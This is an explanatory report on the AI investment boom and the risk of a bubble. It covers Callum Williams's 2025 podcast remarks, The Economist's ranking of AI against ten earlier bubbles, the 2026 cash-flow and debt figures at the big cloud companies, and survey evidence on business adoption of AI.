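# Callum Williams and The Economist on the AI investment boom and the risk of a bubble

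## What Williams said about AI spending and share prices in March 2025

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending on data centres and computer chips, and in the share prices of the companies behind it, that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *What if the AI bubble bursts*, a September 2025 article in The Economist, America's stockmarket gained $21trn in value in under three years, and ten firms accounted for 55% of the rise. Economists disagree about whether the profits from AI will ever justify the investment. The Economist, a weekly newspaper based in London, has published several warnings that they may not, and Callum Williams, one of its writers, has publicly discussed both sides.

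Williams is a senior economics writer who joined *The Economist* in 2014. According to Hachette Book Group's *Callum Williams*, he covers global economic trends, including the labour market and housing. An older biography, Georgina Capel's *Callum Williams*, describes him as the paper's Britain economics correspondent, with an interest in the economies of Russia and Ukraine. His book *The Classical School* (2020) is a history of economic thought told through the lives of twenty thinkers. Harker Aquila, a school newspaper, reported that he listed the economic impact of AI among his subjects in a talk to students.

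### Who wrote what

The Economist prints its articles without bylines, so readers cannot tell which ones Williams wrote. In a newsletter from the summer of 2023, Arjun Ramani, then the paper's global business and economics correspondent, mentioned that he and Williams had written that week's piece on why businesses would be slow to take up AI. The blog The Reductionist reproduced the passage in *AI Vey (Shared as a Public Service.)*. The description fits The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* (2023), from the July 22nd issue, so Williams very probably co-wrote it. He was also a guest on the paper's daily podcast in May 2026, for The Economist's *Fired alarm* (2026), an episode on AI and the history of labour markets. His appearance is weaker evidence, since it shows that he speaks for the paper on the subject but not which articles he wrote.

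The articles about the bubble cannot be attributed to Williams. The Nightly, an Australian news site, credited the September 2025 article only to "The Economist" when it republished it. Josh Roberts, The Economist's capital markets correspondent, explained how to protect a portfolio from an AI crash in the magazine's podcast episode *Stock options*. Williams gave his own view of AI spending and share prices in an interview on Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, released on March 27th 2025. Hsu is a physicist at Michigan State University and the founder of a start-up that sells AI for customer service.

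### Four terms and an example

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capex. It can use this cash to service debt or pay shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*. A valuation is the price investors put on a company, usually judged against its earnings. A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a collapse. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think-tank, regards the price-to-earnings ratio as the clearest indicator of whether a stockmarket looks like a bubble.

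A hypothetical company's operations bring in $100m of cash a year, and it builds a data centre for $120m. Its capex is 120% of its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow is minus $20m, so it must use its savings, borrow or sell shares. It can still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of the data centre over the years of its use. Over six years that comes to $20m a year, which leaves earnings of $80m before tax. Investors value the company at $2bn, or 25 times its current earnings, because they expect earnings to reach $200m. If earnings stay at $80m and investors will then pay only ten times that, the company is worth $800m and its shares have lost 60%. The $2bn was a bubble price, though nobody could have proved it from the accounts at the time.

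### The case for worry

Hsu thought there was a huge bubble in the "magnificent seven", the largest American technology shares, and asked how their prices could ever pay off. He said AI might earn the companies a great deal over five or ten years, but wondered whether investors would wait that long. He also thought it possible that none of this mattered, because superintelligence would arrive and cure cancer overnight.

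Williams first answered that a company looks foolish if it stays out of the data-centre race and a competitor finds the cure for cancer. He called this loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and had suggested a little earlier that it had grown stronger across the West. This explains the spending well, because a very rich company can survive wasting money on a data centre, but missing the next big technology might finish it. So each company builds, even if its managers doubt that all the data centres together will be profitable. This gives shareholders no reassurance, since companies that invest out of fear would spend just as heavily if the returns were never going to come.

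He then cited an argument he credited to Goldman Sachs, and loosely to its "head of equity research or something". Technology companies were going to spend roughly a trillion dollars on AI over four to five years, so what trillion-dollar problem were they solving? The source is almost certainly Jim Covello, who discussed his doubts about the returns on AI capex on Goldman Sachs's own podcast about two years after he first raised them. The question has some force because, to recover a trillion dollars, the companies must sell more than a trillion dollars' worth of services over the life of the equipment, on top of what it costs to run. Williams said it was "unclear" what those services would be.

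Williams said share prices still reflected investors' expectations of "massive, massive revenue growth at these companies for years and years". He doubted that the recent past was much of a guide, because the companies had just enjoyed what he called a once-in-a-generation shock to revenue and earnings. By his rough figures, the share of people working from home rose from about 5% to 20% during the pandemic, and all of them needed software and cloud services. An investor who extrapolates from earnings between 2019 and 2024 is in effect assuming that another shock of similar size will follow.

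### The case for calm

Williams also gave a counterargument, which he attributed to the companies and to people who are bullish on them. In the technology bubble of the late 1990s, the sector's capex went "completely nuts" relative to cash flow, and companies were investing hugely with no cash coming in to support it. But in early 2025 the ratio was roughly in line with its long-run average. Capex had risen a lot, but the companies had become such "money printing machines" since the pandemic that they could pay for it. Williams summed up the argument by saying that the spending "might not be sustainable, but it might not be a big problem".

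The ratio of capex to cash flow looked ordinary because cash flow had grown so much. Williams did not remark that some of this growth came from the pandemic, a shock he did not expect to see again. If cash flow returned to growing at a normal pace while capex kept accelerating, the ratio would stop being reassuring fairly quickly.

Williams's other evidence for calm came from Microsoft. He reported the company's argument that its AI revenue had grown faster, and to a higher level, than revenue from Azure, its cloud-computing arm, had at the same stage, while capital spending was about the same or only a little higher. If the cloud paid off, then AI should too. Williams allowed that this might be true, but he thought AI spending was harder to define than cloud spending, and he could imagine an upper-middle manager with every incentive to classify things as AI "to make the numbers add up".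 He offered no evidence that anyone at Microsoft had done so. Still, when a software subscription includes an AI assistant, somebody has to decide how much of the price is AI revenue, and outsiders have little way of checking.

Hsu added that his company had tested the free models of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, and found that it could swap them in for OpenAI's without loss. The money his customers paid for AI might therefore never reach OpenAI or Microsoft. This problem is separate from slow demand, because even if AI proves enormously useful, the companies now paying for the data centres could fail to collect the revenue.

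Williams did not pick a side, saying "I just go back and forth on this question for sure". He described his writing on AI as being on the "more bearish side", but he was referring to how slowly businesses were adopting it. He called the technology "completely amazing" and said he used it all the time, though he judged the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects AI to end decades of slow progress, "way too bullish". Someone can be pessimistic about adoption without being pessimistic about share prices, but the two views tend to go together because slow adoption delays revenue.

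### Brexit, Russia and the reading of evidence

An earlier part of the conversation, about Brexit, is relevant to how far to trust anyone's view of the boom. In 2016 Williams strongly opposed Brexit, like most people at The Economist. After the vote he noticed that part of him wanted the British economy to collapse as a punishment, and he thinks many others felt the same and went looking for signs of a collapse, which did not come. He concluded that he must not let his dislike of an event influence how he judges the data, though he admitted that this is very hard.

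Williams saw the mistake again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He thought outrage at the invasion was right, but that it led analysts to seize on every bad number about the Russian economy. Forecasters who had expected sanctions to wreck the economy in 2022 moved their predicted recession to 2023 and then to 2024, and in early 2025 writers were again asking whether it would come that year. When The Economist reported that Russia was holding up, some critics said it had fallen for misleading official statistics. Others accepted that the economy was holding up but insisted that it was doomed in the long run. Williams found this reply unsatisfying because it abandoned the question of how the economy was doing now. He also worried that, as a relative optimist on Russia, he might overcorrect and miss the bad data when it arrived.

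Some of this applies to AI. A person who fears for jobs or resents the technology companies has a motive to see a bubble, much as an opponent of Brexit had a motive to see a recession, and can always postpone a predicted crash to next year. Williams used the Russian comparison against the optimists, who kept postponing the date at which businesses would adopt AI in earnest. His doubts about Microsoft's figures fit awkwardly with that comparison, because pessimists about Russia's economy had also doubted the statistics, as a last resort. But he and his colleagues had checked the Russian numbers against private data and found them consistent, whereas he had no comparable data for checking Microsoft's AI revenue.

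Williams's impatience with arguments about the future does not carry over from the Russian economy to share prices. How the Russian economy is doing today is a question that can be answered, but a share price is already a forecast, and nobody can say whether it is too high without making another. A sceptic can still name in advance a number that would count for or against his view. The ratio of capex to cash flow is one such number, and the people who were calm in 2025 had chosen it themselves.

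### The cash-flow argument in 2026

Within about a year, capital spending had begun to exceed operating cash flow at the big cloud companies, starting with Oracle (the others are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta). Oracle's capex reached 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47% four years earlier, The Next Web (2026) reported, and its credit rating was one notch above junk. By July Amazon's free cash flow was also negative, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Free cash flow at Alphabet, Google's parent, was negative too, for the first time in its history, Fortune (2026) noted. As late as May, analysts had expected Alphabet's free cash flow to shrink but stay positive.

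*Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow fell to minus $9.1bn in the third quarter, from minus $5.9bn in the second, and that its capex was $51.4bn, up from $24bn a year before. Operating cash flow was $42.3bn, according to *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026). Capex was therefore 121% of operating cash flow, the figure given in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). As in the example above, the company was profitable while its free cash flow was negative. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative that quarter, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Williams had been talking about the whole sector, so bad quarters at a few companies are not quite conclusive. However, *Big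 Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) found that the five biggest technology companies could no longer cover their spending from operations.

By then, Goldman's trillion dollars looked small. Gerut put the spending of the biggest data-centre builders at $2trn in two years. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Bloomberg's count of more than $3trn in future commitments at the five big cloud companies. Of this, $1.3trn was for leases and $1.9trn for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments had grown almost eightfold in a year. The total is rough because some of the leases run for 30 years, the companies disclose different things, and the sum includes items such as Meta's consumer gadgets and Amazon's content licences.

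The reassurance that Williams passed on in 2025 was therefore fair at the time but no longer held by the autumn of 2026. That does not prove the worriers right. The late-1990s companies in his comparison had almost no cash flow, whereas Alphabet's operations generated $42.3bn in a single quarter, and Meta still held more than $82bn in cash and securities. Customers were also buying. Revenue at Google Cloud, Alphabet's cloud arm, more than doubled in a year to $30.7bn, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, thought that Alphabet had plenty of demand for the build-out but a problem paying for it.

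Growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, and some investors feared that AI was hurting the search business, which has long supplied much of Alphabet's cash. Alphabet also reported a profit of $112bn for the second quarter, but 69% of it was paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, the AI company. A quarter later it booked a paper loss of $8.7bn on its investments. When a company's earnings rise with the valuations of AI firms, its shares look cheap relative to earnings just when those valuations are highest. Paper gains don't distort cash flow in this way, which is one reason to prefer it as a test, as the optimists did, even though it no longer supports their case.

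Alphabet has filled the gap by selling shares. It announced in June that it had raised $84.8bn this way, including $10bn from Berkshire Hathaway, and it expects capex to rise from $200bn in 2026 to $300bn in 2027. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow again until 2028, and plans to rely on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. A company that relies on outside investors, rather than its own cash, can keep building data centres only while they are willing to fund it. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% the day after its third-quarter results.

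## How The Economist ranked AI against ten earlier bubbles

A bursting bubble can ruin an economy or leave it almost unharmed. In September 2025 The Economist tried to judge how bad an AI crash would be by comparing AI with ten past bubbles. The article, *What if the AI bubble bursts* (originally "What if the AI stockmarket blows up?"), ranked a potential AI bubble behind only the three gigantic railway busts of the 19th century.

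### Bubbles and new technologies

The article starts from the idea that bubbles are normal when a new technology appears. Its main evidence is *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), which examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 37 of them, the shares of the companies behind the innovation rose rapidly and then fell. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical and when the public could see it, both of which apply to AI. But the sample contains only innovations that turned out to be major, so it cannot show how often investors get excited about a technology that never becomes important.

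The Economist uses examples to support its claim that the technology usually survives. Britain still has railways after big railway bubbles in the 1840s and 1860s, and Americans still use electric light after losing a lot of money on electric-light companies in the late 1800s. Investors can do badly even when everyone else gains. According to Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas in America between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. The 2018 study, however, found that shares in the innovating companies earned unusually high returns from the start of the bubble to its end. The investors who lost money presumably bought near the top.

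The Economist also expects many of today's leading firms to disappear, and asks who now remembers Corning, "a household name during the dotcom boom". Corning is a poor example, because it still trades on the New York Stock Exchange and the AI boom has brought it business making optical fibre for data centres. Its shares did lose nearly all their value after 2000, which supports the narrower claim that a company can outlive a bubble that ruins many of its shareholders.

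### What sparked the boom

The article judges the harm from a burst bubble by four factors: what sparked the boom, how much companies invested, how long the assets last and who bears the losses. On the first factor, it draws on *Boom and Bust*, a history of bubbles by William Quinn and John Turner. They distinguish bubbles that politicians start, for example by changing taxes or regulations, from those that start with a new technology. Political bubbles do more damage because they encourage investors to move as a herd. In Japan in the late 1980s, lenient property taxes, low interest rates and financial liberalisation produced a huge asset bubble, and the economy stayed sluggish for decades after it burst. No long slump followed the dotcom boom, which began with a new technology.

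The AI boom also had a technological trigger. "Attention is all you need", the paper behind modern language models, came out in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But The Economist thought politicians had begun to encourage the boom. Donald Trump's administration had promised lighter regulation and help with infrastructure, and Gulf governments were investing heavily.

The spark may matter less than the borrowing that tends to come with it. The SPE (2020), a British society of professional economists, noted in its review of *Boom and Bust* that bubbles sparked by government policy often involve a lot of bank lending. The IMF's *Book review of Boom and Bust* says leverage, or investing with borrowed money, has consistently indicated how severe a bust will be. If so, separate scores for the spark and for bank losses partly count the same thing twice. The AI boom's origin in technology would then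 be reassuring only as long as lenders stay out of it.

### How much companies invested

According to The Economist, investment in Britain rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847. When the railway bubble burst, investment fell by half and unemployment doubled. The article presents the rise as railway investment, but the figures probably cover all investment. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts railway investment at 7% of GDP at its peak, half of all investment, and Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (2026) also gives about 7%.

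Railway investment totalled 15-20% of GDP over the 1840s boom. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) gives the same range. The Economist estimated, generously, that American AI firms had invested 3-4% of GDP over four years. It called this "fairly modest" and worried mainly about the forecasts.

Much of the forecast spending has since taken place. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up capex at the five big cloud companies, using company forecasts for most of 2026 and their own estimates for 2027.

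| Year | Capex of the five companies | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155bn | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226bn | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381bn | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755bn | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090bn | 3.4% |

With $150bn for 2023, spending over the four years to 2025 comes to about 3% of a year's GDP, close to the article's estimate. Spending over the four years to 2027 would come to about 7.6%, more than double that but still at most about half of the British railway figure. The comparison is rough, because the companies spend some of the money outside America and some on things like Amazon's warehouses, and the totals leave out smaller builders. The forecasts may also be too low, since Alphabet now plans to spend $300bn in 2027, more than the $255bn Wachter and Wachter had forecast.

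AI looks larger when single years are compared. The 2026 figure of 2.4% is well above the late-1990s telecoms peak, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5%. It is about the same as the 2.5% that American railroads averaged through the 1870s and 1880s, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). Railroad spending peaked at nearly 5% in the early 1870s.

However, a boom's size is not a very good guide to the damage that follows. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, compared AI with six earlier investment booms for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. For AI, they counted only investment in American data centres and chip factories, which came to about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. Japan's commercial-property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to its economy.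 Yet growth slowed most after America's dotcom boom, which was one of the smaller ones.

### How long the assets last

A bubble can leave something useful behind. The railway mania built the backbone of England's rail network, and the fibre-optic cable that companies laid across America in the late 1990s now carries streaming and video calls. But much of what Japanese electronics firms built in the 1980s never served a useful purpose. The Economist estimated that the average American tech firm's assets last nine years, compared with 15 for telecoms assets in the 1990s.

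Infrastructure can last a long time and still not have been worth building. Quinn told Harford that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, which has caused problems ever since. In the 1830s, two to four companies sometimes proposed rival lines between the same places.

The nine-year average covers everything a tech firm owns, so it overstates the life of the chips. The Economist noted in an accompanying editorial, *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, that more than half of the spending had gone on servers and specialised chips that become obsolete in a few years. The buildings and power supplies could have other uses. The journalist Derek Thompson reported in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (2025) that tech firms typically spread the cost of chips and data centres over five years, though most analysts expected them to replace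 their best chips every two or three. He listed this among the warning signs of a bubble.

The difference has a large effect on profits. Aldasoro and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a quarter of a data centre's cost is the building and three-quarters is equipment, so a company that spends $100bn buys $75bn of equipment. Writing this off over three years instead of five raises the annual expense from $15bn to $25bn, which lowers annual pre-tax profit by $10bn. The company must also find the next $75bn two years sooner to keep its capacity. In its annual economic report of June 2026, the BIS (2026) included the speed at which AI infrastructure becomes obsolete among the things that remain uncertain.

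A glut of short-lived assets should clear faster, an advantage the article does not mention. Surplus chips lose their value quickly, whereas surplus fibre could compete with new cable for years. But short-lived assets also leave society with less to show for the money.

### Who bears the losses

When many individuals each lose a little, the economic damage is limited. The Economist gives the American electronics boom of the 1960s and the dotcom boom as examples. In the British railway bust of the 1860s, banks took the losses and cut new lending, which deepened the downturn.

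The 1860s are a useful comparison because there were two crashes within a year. The first, in May 1866, brought down the finance house Overend, Gurney. Odlyzko describes it as mainly a crisis of the financial sector, and the government had to suspend the gold standard. Railway shares fell again in early 1867, by almost as much. This time the losses were spread across many investors, and the market resolved the crisis after the government refused to intervene.

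In 2025 AI looked more like the second case. Morgan Stanley expected tech giants to use their own cash flow to pay for almost half of $2.9trn in data-centre spending between 2025 and 2028. These companies made up about a fifth of the S&P 500's market value but only 2% of the investment-grade bond market, which consists of debt from relatively safe borrowers. The other big investors were likely to be insurers, pension schemes, sovereign-wealth funds and rich families. The Economist thought they would suffer in a crash but were unlikely to bring down the financial system. American banks were exposed mostly through their loans to other lenders.

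That picture changed in 2026, as the companies' capex outgrew their cash flow. By June, AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. The earlier 2% figure is lower because it measured the tech giants' share of all outstanding bonds. That share will soon grow, since they are issuing so many of the new ones.

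Companies have also turned to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent more than $200bn to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing, though these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. They judged the risk to financial stability to be moderate. They also noticed that the funds charged AI companies about the same interest margin as other borrowers while share prices implied huge future profits, so either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much.

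By June the BIS sounded more worried. It described banks' exposure to private credit funds as "growing and opaque". It also warned that companies disclose little about their financing deals, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Tech firms increasingly lease data centres from outside builders on long contracts with exit clauses. If a tech firm uses one, the builder and its lenders bear the loss.

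Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of financial crises, thinks the shift to debt makes AI more like the American railroads of the 1870s, which raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds. He recounts that the banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100m for the Northern Pacific railroad but had raised only $14m by the start of 1873, and began to fill the gap with his depositors' money. In September New York's largest banks stopped lending to him and his bank failed. The stock exchange closed for ten days, and within two years a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

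Cooke's depositors could withdraw their money at any time, whereas most private credit funds lock up investors' money for years, so an exact repeat is unlikely. But according to the BIS, some funds open to ordinary investors have already had to sell assets to meet withdrawal requests.

### How far to trust the ranking

The Economist called its method "rough-and-ready" and gave no weights for the factors in the text. The British railway mania of the 1840s shows how much the weights matter. A new technology was the main trigger, although Parliament helped by approving about 3,000 miles of track in 1845. The railways lasted, and individuals supplied almost all of the money. Odlyzko counts Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters among these investors. Three of the four factors suggest a fairly harmless bubble, yet the mania is presumably one of the three bubbles ranked above AI.

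The likely explanation is that size dominates the ranking. If so, AI's high position in 2025 depended mostly on money that nobody had spent yet, since 3-4% of GDP over four years would not put it near the top. This was a serious weakness then, but it is less serious now because, on Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five big cloud companies will spend $2.2trn between 2025 and 2027. Morgan Stanley's forecast for the whole world was $2.9trn by 2028.

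AI's rank of fourth out of eleven also depends on which ten bubbles The Economist chose for comparison. Including more financial disasters, such as the sub-prime mortgage bubble of the 2000s, would tend to push AI down the list, while including more minor manias would leave it fourth and make that rank look worse. The ranking also doesn't show the distances between entries, so AI could be just behind the railways or far behind them. The four factors are more useful than the ranking because anyone can update them separately. Since 2025 the amount invested and lenders' exposure have both become more worrying.

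### The boom as a race

Williams attributed the data-centre boom to loss aversion, but companies may over-invest even if they weigh gains and losses correctly. In a simple contest, five companies compete for a prize worth $1trn, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each company's best strategy is to spend $160bn, which brings the total to $800bn and leaves each with an average gain of $40bn. If all five spent half as much, their chances would be the same and each would be $80bn better off. But any one of them could then gain by spending more, so an agreement to spend less would collapse.

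*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, applies a more elaborate version of this idea to AI. In its model, investment has some value to society, so the efficient amount is not zero. But because a few winners take most of the market, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and around three times if demand is less responsive to price. Debt makes the outcome worse because, when revenue disappoints, indebted companies must sell specialised hardware at the same time, and the falling prices add to their losses. Companies also own stakes in one another, so the failure of one can spread.

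The estimate of 1.5 depends on only a few companies winning. If many can profit from similar AI models, they have less reason to race. Wachter and Wachter begin with the same spending and reach a much more optimistic result. They assume that companies invest only when they expect at least to break even, and calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment. This figure measures what the companies must believe, and they could be wrong. The calculation also leaves out the central motive in the BIS model, which is to take the prize from a competitor.

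### Where the railway and dotcom comparisons mislead

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous". Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied both the railway and telecoms bubbles, doubts that either is a good guide to AI. Railway and telecoms firms knew early on how they would make money but were wrong about how much. He argued in The Economist's *A history-lover’s guide to the market panic over AI* that nobody yet knew what the main uses of generative AI would be.

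He sees closer parallels in the telegraph and electric light. Charles Brush's arc lamps took an early lead in electric lighting and his company's shares soared, but the lamps were too expensive and Thomas Edison's bulbs replaced them. The comparison offers little reassurance to investors in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

A stronger argument for optimism is that revenue is arriving much sooner than in past booms. Companies in the 1990s laid far more fibre than the internet then needed. Thompson wrote that in 2026 record spending on AI coincided with a similarly historic surge in revenue, which had weakened his belief in a bubble. The investor Paul Kedrosky was not persuaded and defended the comparison with the transcontinental railroads in The Ringer's *Yes AI is a bubble there is no question* (2026).

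Thompson's argument is a good reason not to assume that AI data centres will stand empty as the fibre did. The builders have also been short of electricity and advanced chips, which suggests there is no glut. But the BIS points out that shortages can lead to over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure capacity they may not need later. Some of the revenue is also circular, because chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI laboratories, which then commit to buying chips or computing power. In the dotcom boom, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions to new network operators, which spent the money on the lenders' equipment. Those sales disappeared when the operators defaulted.

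## The gap between AI spending and its measured use, revenue and productivity

The data centres will pay for themselves only if businesses outside the technology industry use AI, pay for it and become more productive as a result. Since mid-2024 The Economist has argued that this is happening too slowly to justify the spending, and it has updated the argument several times with new figures for adoption, revenue and productivity.

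### Few customers in 2024

In mid-2024, The Economist's *Big tech invests $400 billion* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $400bn that year on capital expenditure and research. Investors had added $2trn to the companies' combined market value in a year, which the article took to mean that investors expected an extra $300bn-400bn of annual revenue. Yet even bullish analysts thought Microsoft would make only about $10bn from generative AI that year.

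Only 5% of American businesses had used AI in the previous fortnight, according to the Census Bureau. One consultant said that some of his clients suffered from "pilotitis", running so many small trials that they could not tell where to invest. Other companies were putting off big projects because AI was improving so fast that whatever they bought would soon be out of date.

Investors did not seem to expect much from AI's users either. Goldman Sachs had made an index of companies, such as Walmart, whose earnings would rise most if AI raised their productivity. Since the end of 2022 their shares had done no better than the market. This is weaker evidence than the adoption figures, because competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers. If every grocer uses AI to cut costs, prices fall and no grocer becomes much more profitable.

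The article also cited a survey of Danish workers by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. The average respondent estimated that ChatGPT could in theory halve the time needed for about a third of their tasks. Humlum's research found that, in practice, chatbots had made no real difference to earnings or working hours, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn’t Boosting the Economy*.

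### Williams on why firms were slow

Williams relied on the same Census survey when he spoke on Manifold in March 2025. He said adoption had risen from "four to 5 percent" in September 2023 to about 7%, or perhaps 12-13% if larger firms were given more weight. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the starting figure as 3.7%, so adoption had nearly doubled in eighteen months. It was still low, and Williams said "even I have been surprised by how slow it's been".

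Hsu offered an explanation from his own business. His company's AI could answer customers' calls for less than a tenth of the hourly cost of a person, but call-centre managers rarely wanted it because they would lose most of their staff and be blamed if the system failed. Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person making a decision does not share his employer's interests.

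He then suggested, "thinking out loud", that the speed of adoption depends on how complicated the technology and the firms are. A chatbot is easier to install than electric power in a factory. But American firms are much larger and more bureaucratic than they were when electricity arrived, so they may be slower to adopt even a simple tool.

The Census data seem to contradict Williams, because large firms use AI the most. In the first months of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But a large firm has more chances to answer yes, since one department's use is enough. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, makes this point and adds that the effect on a large firm's business may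 be smaller. Williams was also comparing today's firms with those of a century ago, and a survey of today's firms cannot test that comparison.

### Revenue of $50bn

In September 2025 The Economist estimated that the West's leading AI firms had annual revenue of $50bn from the technology. This was less than 2% of the $2.9trn that Morgan Stanley forecast would be invested in data centres from 2025 to 2028.

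The 1.7% ratio compares one year's revenue with four years' spending. Spending averages $725bn a year, and $50bn in revenue is about 7% of that. Even 7% is a little unfair, because it compares current revenue with spending on data centres that mostly did not exist yet.

A better test is whether revenue was enough to pay for the equipment companies had already bought. David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, estimated that AI infrastructure from 2023 and 2024 needed about $800bn of sales over its lifetime to earn a good return, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). If the chips last three to five years, that means $160bn-270bn a year. Revenue of $50bn was between a fifth and a third of that, which is a large shortfall but much smaller than one would infer from the 1.7%.

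The same article cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which concluded that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 AI projects that companies had announced. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI systems designed for business tasks, 20% had run a trial and 5% had successfully put one into use. Most of the 95% had therefore never run a trial, and about a quarter of the organisations that ran one had gone on to use a system successfully.

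The technology writer Azeem Azhar (2025) called the study's method "deeply flawed". He described the result as a 95% failure rate for pilot projects, a common reading that makes the result sound much worse than it was. The sample was also small, and conference attendees are not typical of business people.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence for a similar conclusion. The paper draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

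### An apparent fall in adoption

In November 2025 AI adoption seemed to be falling. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* (originally "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening") used the Census data to estimate an adoption rate weighted by each firm's number of workers. The rate had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms with more than 250 employees.

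Some possible explanations were harmless. Trade wars and uncertain interest rates may have made companies wait, and technologies often spread in fits and starts, as home computers did in the 1980s. But middle managers might also have set up AI projects to please their bosses and then quietly dropped them. A survey by Dayforce, a software firm, found that 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees. Or companies may have been disappointed. In a poll of executives by the consultancy Deloitte and Hong Kong University, 45% said that returns from AI had fallen short of their expectations, and only 10% said they had exceeded them.

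The fall was probably mostly noise. Azhar had already objected to a similar reading of the Census figures in September. He cited Paul Kedrosky's finding that adoption was rising in most industries and that the sharp swings looked like sampling error. Kedrosky is convinced that AI is a bubble, so he had no motive to make adoption look stronger than it was.

The other surveys in the article do not support a lasting decline either. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that use of generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. But three months later The Economist used the same researchers' figures to show a rise, from roughly 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, so the June figure looks like an outlier. In another survey, Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues found that 41% of the labour force used generative AI at work in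 November 2025, up from 31% a year before. Allen notes that the latest quarter's growth was the strongest since the survey began, which means the article came out just as adoption was speeding up.

Its argument about revenue is stronger. Big tech firms were going to spend $5trn on AI infrastructure by 2030, and JPMorgan Chase thought they would need about $650bn a year in AI revenue to make this worthwhile, 13 times what they were earning. That target amounts to 13 cents a year for each dollar invested, which is not especially demanding. At that rate, revenue would take nearly eight years to match the outlay, even before the cost of electricity and staff, and few of the chips will last that long.

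### What the Census Bureau was counting

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". EIG, an American think-tank, pointed out that this leaves out uses such as marketing and accounting. A bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. Allen explains that the bureau chose the narrow wording to capture significant use of AI. Williams had understood the survey this way, describing the question as whether firms were "meaningfully using AI to do something big".

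On November 17th, three days before the data release that prompted The Economist's article, the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from about 10% in September to 17.3%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion (2026)*, a working paper from the bureau, found an employment-weighted rate of 32% between November and January, almost three times The Economist's 11%.

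The Economist had also described its 11% as the share of Americans using AI at work, but the survey records whether companies use AI, not how many of their employees do. A company with 10,000 employees counts in full even if only ten of them use AI, and a company that answers no may employ many people who use it on their own. Surveys of workers, such as Bick's, are a better source for the share of people using AI at work.

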